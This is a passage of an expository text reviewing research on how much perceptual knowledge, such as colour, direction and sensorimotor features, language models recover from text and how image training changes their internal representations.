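Information theory puts a limit on the whole chain. Let W be the scene, P what people perceived, T all the collected text and θ the weights. If each step depends on the scene only through the step before it, then

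I(W; θ) ≤ I(W; T) ≤ I(W; P)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. No training method can recover from the text what no writer put into it.

But T is the whole collection, and different writers leave out different things. Thousands of sentences mention orange along with fire, rust, pumpkins or the word "reddish". Together they can place orange close to red, even if nobody states how close. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found a small-scale version of this effect. They averaged a language model's vectors for several captions of the same photograph. The average became easier to predict from a vision network's activations for that photograph as they added captions, up to about ten.

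### Comparing two sets of distances

To measure how much text conveys about the perceived world, researchers have to compare a model's vectors with human perception. The two share no coordinates, so representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between items in one with the distances between the same items in the other.

Take red, orange and blue. CIELAB is a colour space with coordinates for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow, designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. On a standard screen, red is at about (53, 80, 67), orange at (75, 24, 79) and blue at (32, 79, −108). Suppose that a model's vectors for the three words, cut down to two numbers each, are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). Each set of distances makes a table, which has only three different entries because the distance from red to blue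 is also the distance from blue to red:

| Pair | Distance in CIELAB | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 61 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Red and blue | 176 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Orange and blue | 200 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The last step is to correlate the two tables. Researchers often use the Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks. With d as the difference in rank for each pair and n as the number of pairs,

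ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5

Three colours are too few to show anything, because a random ordering would score 0.5 or more half the time. Twenty colours give 190 pairs, and a random ordering would be very unlikely to score that high.

The method's score doesn't depend on the direction of the axes, because rotating or reflecting all the model's vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged.

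### Colours and directions

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues applied this method to colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They compared text-derived representations of one-word colour terms with the CIELAB positions of colour chips, and also tried to map one space onto the other with a linear function. They found a significant correspondence both ways. Warm colours matched better than cool ones, partly because people use the words differently, for example in how strongly a word is tied to particular phrases.

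*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) shows that the result also depends on the layer. The match with CIELAB was strongest in the early-to-intermediate layers and declined towards the output, where the layers select a word. A study of only the last layer would therefore underestimate what a model has learned about colour. The match was also stronger for descriptions that contained a basic term such as "red". As a check on the method, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the CIELAB coordinates themselves, which scored high, and with shuffled coordinates, which scored close to zero.

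Networks that receive images may capture finer detail. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of sixteen networks. In that comparison, CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, came closest to the fine structure of people's judgments of colour similarity.

Similarity analysis can show that the structure of a model's representations matches another structure, but not that the model could connect those representations to anything outside text. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 could make such a connection after seeing a few examples. The examples for directions showed a small grid drawn in text characters and gave the word for a position in it, while those for colours paired names with numerical colour codes. The models then had to name new cases. In a harder version,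 they saw examples of only "north" and "east" and had to identify south and west. The small GPT-2 models, with around 100 million parameters, did badly, but the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion, succeeded in several cases.

GPT-3 might have seen similar grids on the web, where north is nearly always at the top, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. This changed the meaning of every direction word but kept the relations between the words the same. According to a summary by AI-SCHOLAR, GPT-3's first answer was right about 45 per cent of the time in both the original and the rotated worlds, which is evidence against memorised grids. But the twenty examples in the prompt for this test covered all the directions, so the model may have learned the rotated meanings from them. The south and west test is better evidence that the model had already learned from text how directions relate.

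Patel and Pavlick concluded that text might provide enough conceptual structure that grounding a model would take little further data. Both models they tested are now several generations old, but the idea still looks plausible for words with a well-known structure. The later experiments with words on grids, described in the previous section, showed that it works less well for structures a model has just learned from a prompt.

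### Flowers, from feeling to smell to touch

Colours and directions are favourable cases, because people have words for them and often use these words in relation to one another. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, covered a much wider range. They asked four models to rate 4,442 English words, including "flower" and "justice", on eighteen dimensions:

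- The seven *non-sensorimotor* dimensions were valence (how good or bad the thing is), dominance, arousal, size, gender, concreteness and imageability. For these, the researchers used a slightly larger set of 5,553 words.
- The six *sensory* dimensions were touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste and sensations inside the body.
- The five *motor* dimensions asked how much people experience the thing through actions of the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, and head.

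The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms, with 829 raters, and the Lancaster Norms, with 3,500. The models were 2023 and early 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Each model rated the words four times. The models got the same instructions as the human raters, except that they were asked how "human beings" experience a thing, because the original wording led one model to reply that it had no body.

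Xu and colleagues compared the models with people in two ways. For each dimension, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people significantly less than those people agreed with one another. They then used similarity analysis to compare whole profiles of ratings, since two words can both score high on smell, as "pasta" and "roses" do, and still be very different. The last two rows of the table average the results for each company's two models:

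| | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with no significant shortfall | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |
| Similarity analysis, OpenAI models | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Similarity analysis, Google models | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Agreement fell from the non-sensorimotor dimensions to the sensory ones and was generally weakest for the motor ones. This order held for both concrete and abstract words, but the table shows that the decline differed between model families. The OpenAI models arranged words by their sensory profiles almost as well as by their non-sensorimotor ones and fell behind only on movement. The Google models had already lost most of their agreement on the sensory dimensions, where PaLM also failed to return ratings for nearly half of the words. The models' difficulty with movement is therefore better supported than their difficulty with the senses.

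Comparing a model with individual people is also a fairly lenient standard. If each person's rating is a shared opinion plus random noise, and two people correlate at 0.36, then each correlates with the shared opinion at √0.36, or 0.6. A model that correlates with the shared opinion at only 0.6 would correlate with each person at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and so appear as good as another human. The models that fell short of this standard on smell or leg movements were therefore a fair distance from the shared opinion.

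Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement fares worst. People describe their movements less often than what they see or hear, and knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. They contrast this with colour, which people blind from birth can learn about through language. More detailed writing could reduce the first problem, since that information is lost when people describe their experience, but the second would remain however much they wrote.

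### Did images make the difference?

Unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini had images in their training data. To test whether this mattered, Xu and colleagues calculated how strongly each dimension correlates with sight in the human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on the dimensions most correlated with sight, and this correlation explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26 per cent.

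General improvement in the model would not obviously explain why GPT-4's gains follow this pattern. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and two other results weaken the case that images caused the gains. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that accepts images, and found that its ratings for sight correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.08). A convincing test would need to compare models that differ only in whether they received images.

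Wu and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a model can rate words poorly even when it has the relevant knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its score in the similarity analysis rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Even a version fine-tuned only on sensory ratings of Dutch words reached 0.577 on the English words, and its score on the motor dimensions rose from 0.105 to 0.345. A few thousand ratings can hardly teach a model what every other word feels like, so the model must already have had much of the relevant information and learned from the ratings how to express it on the scale. Training on similar material in question-and-answer form helped far less, so the improvement depended on the format. GPT-4o-mini has also been trained on images, so some of this knowledge may not come from text.

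### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, text and images are different shadows of the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) summarises one reason to expect this convergence, which is that every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for networks that are good at many tasks.

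Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision network turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each pair i, they listed the k pictures closest to picture i and the k captions closest to caption i, with k = 10, and counted how many pairs were on both lists:

sᵢ = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

The value sᵢ is the fraction of neighbours that are the same, so it is 0.3 if three of the ten are the same. The alignment score is the average of sᵢ. Language models that were better at predicting text got higher scores.

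Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this test shows only coarse agreement. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only two cars, and any two sensible models will then make them nearest neighbours. In a set of millions, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for DINOv2, a vision network trained without text, and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the measure itself was working.

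The score did stay stable when k was kept at one per cent of the set's size, about the share Huh and colleagues had used (10 of 1,024). Text and vision models thus agree on which one per cent of items are most similar to a given item, but hardly at all on which few are closest. Among language models stronger than those in the original study, better scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning also no longer come with closer alignment to DINOv2.

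Incomplete captions seem to explain only part of the mismatch between language and vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement between the two kinds of model, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement, measured by similarity analysis, was then 51 to 58 per cent of that among vision networks. They conclude that both kinds of model represent the fine detail but organise it differently. However, when they compared only photographs within the same category, agreement reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level among vision networks, which suggests a smaller difference. A language model that reads a detailed description of a dog may therefore capture much of what distinguishes that dog from others.

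The alignment between vision and language models seems to depend more on a scene's content than on its appearance. A study by He and colleagues found that turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not reduce the alignment, but removing the objects or the background did.

### Moving a word into a picture

Even if the distances in two models agree, one model might not be able to use the other's representations. Murphy and Brostow tested this by checking whether a single rotation could turn one model's J-lens vectors into another's. J-lens vectors are the directions in a model's activations that promote particular words.

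Suppose that model A has red at (1, 0) and blue at (−0.6, 0.8), and model B has red at (0, 1) and blue at (−0.8, −0.6). A quarter turn, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x), maps both words correctly. If A has orange at (0.8, 0.6), the same turn predicts that B has it at (−0.6, 0.8), although orange played no part in finding the turn. With thousands of dimensions and imperfect agreement, the researchers look for the rotation R that minimises

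Σ ‖R aₜ − bₜ‖²

over a set of shared words t, where aₜ and bₜ are the two models' vectors. R may also include a reflection, but it can't stretch or distort. It will work on new words only if both models arrange words in nearly the same shape.

Murphy and Brostow used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, to those of Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. They subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to Qwen's representation of a photograph of a dog. Neither word had been used in the fitting. Qwen answered that the picture showed an elephant. When the photograph showed two dogs side by side and the vector was added to only one half, Qwen reported the new object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests, averaged over four source models and several pairs of objects. A rotation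 fitted to mismatched words never worked. In tests on whole images, the J-lens vectors succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for fixed word vectors.

Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which may have arranged its visual representations to suit words, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test on nineteen image classifiers that had never processed text and whose 1,000 categories were labelled only by number. A rotated vector from a language model multiplied the odds of the intended category, relative to the others, by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was only 23 per cent as strong as that of the classifier's own vector. Two thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories, and the intended category ranked above all its relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. As in Koepke and colleagues' results, the broad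 category transferred more reliably than the exact kind.

The categories came from people, who had sorted the photographs by what they would call each one. DINOv2, which learned without such labels, showed no comparable match in J-space. Text and images may therefore agree best on distinctions that language already makes.

### Relations and their anchor

Text conveys relations between perceived things, and it does this best for relations people often write about, such as which objects are alike, roughly how colours are arranged, which directions are opposite, and what is pleasant or exciting. It conveys much less about body movements and about differences people rarely put into words, such as the angle of a parked car. The fine-tuning experiment with GPT-4o-mini suggests that models do have some of the information they seem to lack, but that it is hard to draw out.

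The relations between concepts can also leave open which concept is which. If a model had the relations between colours right but the whole arrangement rotated, with red where green should be, similarity analysis would give it the same score. Patel and Pavlick's rotated grids are an extreme case, because the relations between north, east, south and west don't determine which way is up on the page. Each successful transfer needed extra information to settle this, whether twenty examples in a prompt or 1,446 matching words. Colour space is less regular than a compass, so its shape alone may rule out most wrong matches. For directions, a model needs at least some examples from outside the text, which a camera could supply.

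## What image and sensor input changes inside the model

A camera gives a language model vectors computed from light instead of words. While an image is in the prompt, these vectors are activations that the model can use to answer. But developers first have to train the model on images, which changes the same weights that process text. This training could therefore change how the model handles text even when the prompt has no image.

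### From pixels to the residual stream

Developers build most VLMs by attaching a vision encoder to an existing language model. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, describe how an image enters Qwen2.5-VL, whose language part started out as the text-only model Qwen2.5:

1. The vision encoder, itself a transformer, divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each.
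2. A small network, often called the projection, converts these vectors into ones of the length that the language model uses.
3. The software places the results in the sequence, where the embeddings of words would otherwise go.

In LLaVA, another VLM, the projection has two layers and the same form as the feed-forward part of a transformer. If p is the vector for a patch, the language model receives

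v = g(p W₁) W₂

This vector, v, starts its own residual stream, as a word's embedding does, and attention heads at later positions read it through the same matrices they use for words. A word's embedding is always a row of the embedding matrix, but v can take any value, so it can represent a shade of orange that has no name.

Qwen2.5-VL's developers first trained the encoder to match images with captions. They then trained the whole model, including the language model's weights, on questions about images, and finally adapted it to long videos.

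Chameleon, a model from Meta, instead uses a shared vocabulary for images and text. Its image tokeniser compares the vector for each part of an image with a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook, and keeps only the closest entry's number. This number serves as a token, with its own row in the embedding matrix alongside the words. An image becomes 1,024 tokens. If the codebook has 8,192 entries, each token carries at most log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits, and the whole image at most about 13,300. That is far more than the 3.5 bits in a basic colour term, but detail finer than the codebook can represent is lost. The model can predict image tokens in the same way as words, so it can also generate images. BAGEL and Janus-Pro combine both approaches, using separate routes for understanding and generating images and a single language model shared by the two.

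In all these designs, the function α that turns the world into input now includes a camera. People chose the photographs and wrote the accompanying captions and questions, so the model's link to the world still depends partly on human language.

### How a word becomes attached to a thing

A model with an image encoder and a projection still has to learn that the word "book" goes with the patches that show a book. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how such links form in small networks trained from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcribers had also noted what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. The researchers gave every word two separate tokens, one for the scene notes and one for speech. To an untrained network, the two tokens for "book" were therefore as different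 as the tokens for "book" and "horse".

The test asks whether seeing a thing in the scene helps the network predict its name in speech. In one example, the notes say that the child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The network should now give the spoken word "book" a higher probability than it would if the notes had mentioned a toy. For a word v, Wu and colleagues define the *grounding information gain* as

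G(v) = average of [log P(v in speech | c, v in scene) − log P(v in speech | c, u in scene)]

Suppose that "book" has a probability of 0.20 after a scene with a book and 0.05 after a scene with a toy. The difference in log probability is log(0.20 / 0.05) = log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. The score is the average of this difference over ten contexts c and 99 other nouns u, and then over 100 nouns v. A network that ignores the scene scores zero.

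In transformers, the gain rose steadily during training. Early on, it was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared in the same stretch of training text, but this correlation later weakened while the gain kept growing. Wu and colleagues conclude that simple co-occurrence can't fully explain the gain. It can't fully explain the differences between words, but the network could learn only from which tokens appeared near which others. The correlation would also weaken if the network had simply seen every common noun often enough.

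The more informative result is where in the network the connection is made. In a 12-layer transformer, the flow of information from the object in the scene to the position where the network predicts its name was strongest in layers 7 to 9. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, carried much of it. Wu and colleagues call these *aggregate heads*, and count a head as one if at least 30 per cent of its estimated effect on the prediction runs along this path. They then set the heads' outputs to zero and measured the surprisal of the right word, which is −log P and goes up as the word becomes less probable:

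| Heads set to zero | Scene described in notes | Scene shown in a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | 7.69 |
| Randomly chosen heads | 4.76 | 8.11 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 8.96 |

With natural logarithms, a rise from 4.77 to 5.62 means the right word became less than half as probable. Another group of heads, in layers 3 and 4, collected information at the object's position, but removing these heads did no damage.

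The activations at the object's position encode that this scene contains a book. The weights must contain the translation from the scene token to the spoken word, since the tokeniser provides none. This translation is much like factual recall, where an attention head extracts an attribute from the vector for a subject.

The notes in the first experiment are words that a transcriber typed, so that experiment is about connecting two sets of symbols, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The photographs are a better test. They trained a transformer on dialogues about photographs and fed it patch vectors from DINOv2, a vision network trained without any text. To make the mismatched scenes, they used an image generator to paint over the object. The gain was smaller than with notes, but it developed in the same way. The aggregate heads were again in the middle layers. Here, a head counted as aggregate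 if at least 70 per cent of its image-to-text effect came from the patches showing the object. Wu and colleagues also found many heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, but they didn't test the effect of removing them.

The same training failed with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries everything forward in a fixed-size state. Having the right object in the input hardly helped them, and their small gain followed co-occurrence more and more closely. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the compressed state and the lack of any way to look up an earlier token by its content. Compression can't be the whole reason, because Mamba-2, a newer design that also has a fixed-size state, did learn the connection.

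### Removing the direction between text and images

These experiments show what a model does with a scene that is in front of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked instead for effects of image training on prompts that contain only text. They averaged a model's vectors for text, μ_text, and for images, μ_image, and took the direction from one to the other:

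v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

While the model read a text-only question, they removed this direction from the residual stream h:

h ← h − α (hᵀv) v

With α = 1, h has no component left along v. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then hᵀv = 2, and h becomes (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to v. If the model doesn't use this direction for text, removing it should make little difference.

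In Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions that describe a route in words and ask where it leads. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on questions about Boolean logic, which need only rules for "and", "or" and "not". None of the 101 random directions tested had a comparable effect when removed. Removing other directions that held as much of the activation did no selective damage, so the effect isn't just due to removing a large part of the signal.

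These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The navigation questions have two possible answers, and Chameleon-7B was right about 41 per cent of the time to begin with. A model that could no longer tell directions apart but kept answering would get about half of them right. To fall to 14 per cent, Chameleon must mostly have given the wrong answer or no usable answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that for such tasks the changes partly reflect a shift in which answers the model gives, and they base their strongest claims on other tests.

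The best of these used Qwen3-VL-8B, with text questions such as what a scene would look like from another person's position:

| Text-only task, Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking another perspective, easier version | 59.3 | 27.3 |
| Taking another perspective, harder version | 68.7 | 26.0 |
| Recalling colours and materials from a description | 100.0 | 96.0 |
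| Tracking objects' colours through 3 changes | 100.0 | 79.3 |
| Tracking objects' colours through 12 changes | 96.0 | 44.0 |

On the perspective questions, the model still gave complete answers but scored barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance, while random directions changed its accuracy by at most 4 points. So the model does use this direction for some spatial questions, but it also uses it to track colours over many changes. In the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy on simple recall of colours and materials also fell, from 100 to 29 per cent. The direction may therefore be involved in tracking a described scene, whether or not the question is about space.

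The effect also varies between models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the intervention hardly affected accuracy on the navigation questions on which Chameleon-7B had done so badly. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it raised accuracy on them by 39 points in one set-up and lowered it by 13 in another. In Chameleon-30B, seven ways of calculating the direction had no selective effect, and the researchers had to pass real images through the whole model to find one that did. They validate their choices on held-out questions, but a positive result is easier to find when they can vary the direction, layer and strength for each model.

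### Did image training create the direction?

A direction that separates text from images could have existed in some form before the model saw any images. To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed Chameleon's direction from the text-only model LLaMA-7B. Navigation accuracy fell by only 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 points when they removed it from the same early layers of Chameleon. They conclude that image training made Chameleon depend on the direction.

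This comparison can't support that conclusion. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on text and images together, so LLaMA-7B isn't an earlier version of it. Two networks trained separately will usually represent the same thing in different directions, so Chameleon's direction would probably do little in LLaMA even if LLaMA had an equivalent of its own. Zhang and colleagues report that such directions are specific to a model and generally don't transfer between families.

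The Qwen models make a better comparison, because each Qwen VLM started out as a text-only Qwen model. Removing a direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B damaged spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than control tasks. For a direction found in Qwen3-VL-8B, this gap was about 34 points in the language model that Qwen3-VL-8B started from and 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B itself, although removing the direction also lowered the language model's scores on every task by about 5 points. The text models therefore already depended on these directions before image training, though the developers of Qwen3 haven't fully published its training data, so it may have learned something from images. Zhang and colleagues say that image training amplified and purified the direction, but these figures support purification much better than amplification.

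Learning to produce images may matter more than learning to recognise them. In BAGEL and Janus-Pro, removing the direction for the image-generating route selectively harmed performance on spatial tasks, while removing the one for the understanding route did not. A probe could still read spatial information from BAGEL's understanding route, so this is another case of information that is present but not clearly used. However, removing the generating direction in BAGEL also lowered its score on a test of school mathematics by 53.6 points, so the effect there wasn't limited to spatial tasks.

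### Counting shapes without seeing them

Singh and colleagues reasoned that if training on images teaches a language model to picture what it reads, a VLM should do better than its text-only counterpart on text problems that are easier to solve with a picture.

They wrote programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, and asked the models how many of each there were. Suppose that a program draws these four lines:

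- (0, 0) to (6, 0)
- (5, 3) to (1, 3)
- (6, 0) to (5, 3)
- (1, 3) to (0, 0)

The lines form a trapezium, a closed shape with one pair of parallel sides. This is obvious in a drawing, but a reader working from the coordinates has to figure out which lines meet and at what angles, which is a lot of work with up to eight shapes in shuffled order. A model scored a point only if both counts were right.

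The researchers compared Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5, both at 72 billion parameters, and Pixtral with Mistral Nemo, the text model it was built from, both at 12 billion. Both vision-language models did well when they saw the drawing. When they had only the code, they did about as badly as the text-only models, even when they were given worked examples and could reason in writing.

Probes on the activations gave the same result. A linear probe estimated the number of rectangles more accurately from a model's vectors for the code than from a random network's, but it was no more accurate for the VLMs than for the text-only models. In a second test, the researchers fitted a linear map between the code vectors and DINOv2's vectors for the drawings, then checked how often it matched a program with its own drawing. The VLMs again had no clear advantage, either on the drawings or on ordinary photographs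 and their captions.

It doesn't follow that a text model has nothing to gain from images. Singh and colleagues made a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the student, and removed its vision encoder. The original, or teacher, received a drawing, and the student received the code for the same drawing. At the marker that opens the model's reply, they trained the student's vector in each layer to match the teacher's:

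loss = average over layers and examples of ‖ĥ_student − ĥ_teacher‖²

Here ĥ is the residual-stream vector scaled to length 1, and the average is also taken over its dimensions. During this training, neither model received a question or the right counts. Afterwards, the student usually counted shapes from code better than both the original VLM and the text-only model. It was also better on drawings with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on drawings with up to four. The gains were modest when the prompt included examples. The student's score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5 to 70.1 per cent.

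Some of this improvement could come from practice with this kind of code. A good control would be another student trained on the same code paired with the wrong drawings. If it improved just as much, the pictures would have contributed nothing. The wider range of shape counts makes that less likely, but all the evidence comes from one artificial task.

### Where the two studies still disagree

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

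| | Ablation study | Shape-counting study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten models from six families | Two VLMs and their text-only counterparts |
| Text-only task | Routes, positions, changes of perspective | Shapes specified by coordinates |
| Measure | Accuracy lost when a direction is removed | Difference in accuracy between paired models |
| Result | VLMs use a direction that separates text from images | VLMs are no better than text-only models |

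Both results can be true. Suppose a text model uses one direction to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. After training on images, it still answers 60 correctly, but it now uses another direction, which also separates text from images. Ablating (removing) the new direction would ruin the model's performance, even though training on images didn't improve its score. Ablation shows whether a model depends on a direction, but measuring what training added requires comparing scores from before and after.

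The two studies nearly agree on Qwen2.5, the only family for which both have a text-only model to compare with. The direction already had an effect before any training on images, and training on images did not improve the counting. But their general claims still conflict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image training reshapes how models reason about text, while Singh and colleagues conclude that it lets a model use an image in the prompt but doesn't lead it to picture what it reads. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Jiayu Wang and others, in which VLMs did better than their language models on spatial questions in text, contrary to what happened with the shapes.

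The tasks may account for some of this. A sentence such as "turn left and take three steps" resembles the captions and questions in image training much more than a list of coordinates does. To test whether the student that learned to imitate its teacher uses a visual representation, researchers could remove the direction from the student, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL while they count shapes. If the student does use one, the removal should reduce its performance most. Until then, the paired comparison is the better evidence on whether ordinary image training helps with text, and it suggests that such training helps very little.

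### Questions about the senses

Shape counting is a narrow test, but broader comparisons also find small differences. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, sound, touch, taste and smell, all in text. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another which way the opening of a "7" faces after a turn of 45 degrees. Four of the VLMs they tested had a text-only counterpart:

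| Text-only model and VLM | Visual questions (% right) | Other senses (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 |

The average gain over all the questions was 2.32 points, which Yang and colleagues call no clear advantage. But all four VLMs improved on the visual questions, by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 1.4 on the others. Each gain is small enough to be partly due to chance, but together they suggest that images helped. On the visual questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored about 13 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter one, a much larger gain than images gave.

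The models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern across the senses is still interesting. People did about equally well on visual questions (85 per cent) and on the rest (88 per cent), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 60 per cent on the visual questions and 92 per cent on the rest. It had never tasted or touched anything, so it must have learned from text which foods are bitter and which fruits are rough. The hardest visual questions for the models were about turning, folding or moving something, where remembering a fact isn't enough.

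Yang and colleagues also tested whether models place a word closer to its synonym than to its opposite. VisualBERT, which learned from images and captions, scored 64 per cent, while the text-only BERT scored 72 per cent. CLIP, another image-and-caption network, had the highest score on visual words, at 75 per cent, but scored lower than BERT on words for the other senses. Many models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", probably because their spellings are similar.

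### Images before a small vocabulary

Large models are trained on so much text that images may add little to what they represent about the world. Researchers can test this with models trained on much less text, as in the BabyLM challenge, which limits training to roughly as many words as a child hears. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) reports that most earlier entries that added images didn't beat the text-only baselines, and that some got worse at language because captions are a poor sample of it.

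Bylinina put visual information into a language model's starting word embeddings, which are normally random numbers, instead of training the model on captions. She gathered 563,000 labelled regions of photographs, averaged a vision network's vectors for all the regions with a given label, and used the average as the starting embedding for that word. The vision networks she used had learned from images alone. From those starting embeddings, the language model trained only on text, about 10 million words repeated ten times.

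Accuracy on a test of object properties rose by 1.3 points on average, with gains in all nine combinations of vocabulary size and vision network. Performance on grammar did not change consistently. On a second test, which compared sentences such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", accuracy rose by 2.2 to 2.9 points in three repeated runs.

Unexpectedly, this information survives in the distances between word embeddings rather than in their individual positions. By the end of training on text, the embeddings had moved so far that their average cosine similarity to their starting positions was only about 0.15, where 1 would mean the same direction. But the distances between words still resembled those between their images. In a similarity analysis like the one used for colours, the correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the same words in a model that started from random numbers.

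The images also made the model slightly better at predicting function words such as "the" and "every", although this made no difference on any benchmark. The model improved even though these words label parts of photographs only within longer phrases, which makes their starting vectors averages over many unrelated scenes.

Bylinina couldn't show that the gains on object properties came from the words that had images. Those words were also the most common, and once she matched words by frequency, noun pairs with and without images gained about equally. She then generated pictures for 1,155 more words, but this added nothing. It was a poor test because several words could share one generated scene, which made their starting vectors nearly alike. The results fit the idea that images help when text is scarce, but the gains are small even at this scale.

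### Sound and touch

The design of a VLM can also work with sensors other than cameras. An encoder can turn readings from a microphone, a touch sensor or a motion sensor in a wristband into vectors, and a projection can then pass these to a language model. Whether the new input improves the representation of meaning depends on what the encoder already represents.

*The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) compares how training with images affects a speech network and a text network. The speech network, wav2vec2, learns from recordings cut into 20-millisecond frames. It was compared with FaST-VGS+, a version trained further to match spoken captions with pictures. The text network, BERT, was compared with a version trained on pictures and written captions. All four networks processed single words without pictures.

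To see whether words with related meanings lay close together, the researchers sorted 117 words into nine groups, such as vegetables, vehicles and emotions. For each word, they calculated a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the word's average distance from its own group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

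| Average score in the best layer | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| BERT trained with pictures | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| wav2vec2, speech only | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| FaST-VGS+, speech with pictures | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Training with pictures made the groups by meaning clearer in the text network and less clear in the speech network. But it made the speech network better at representing different recordings of a word as the same word, which makes sense if the training has to match many voices saying "dog" with pictures of dogs. Sauter and colleagues suggest that current visual training methods can sharpen groups by meaning only in a network that already represents meaning prominently, whereas a speech network mostly represents sound.

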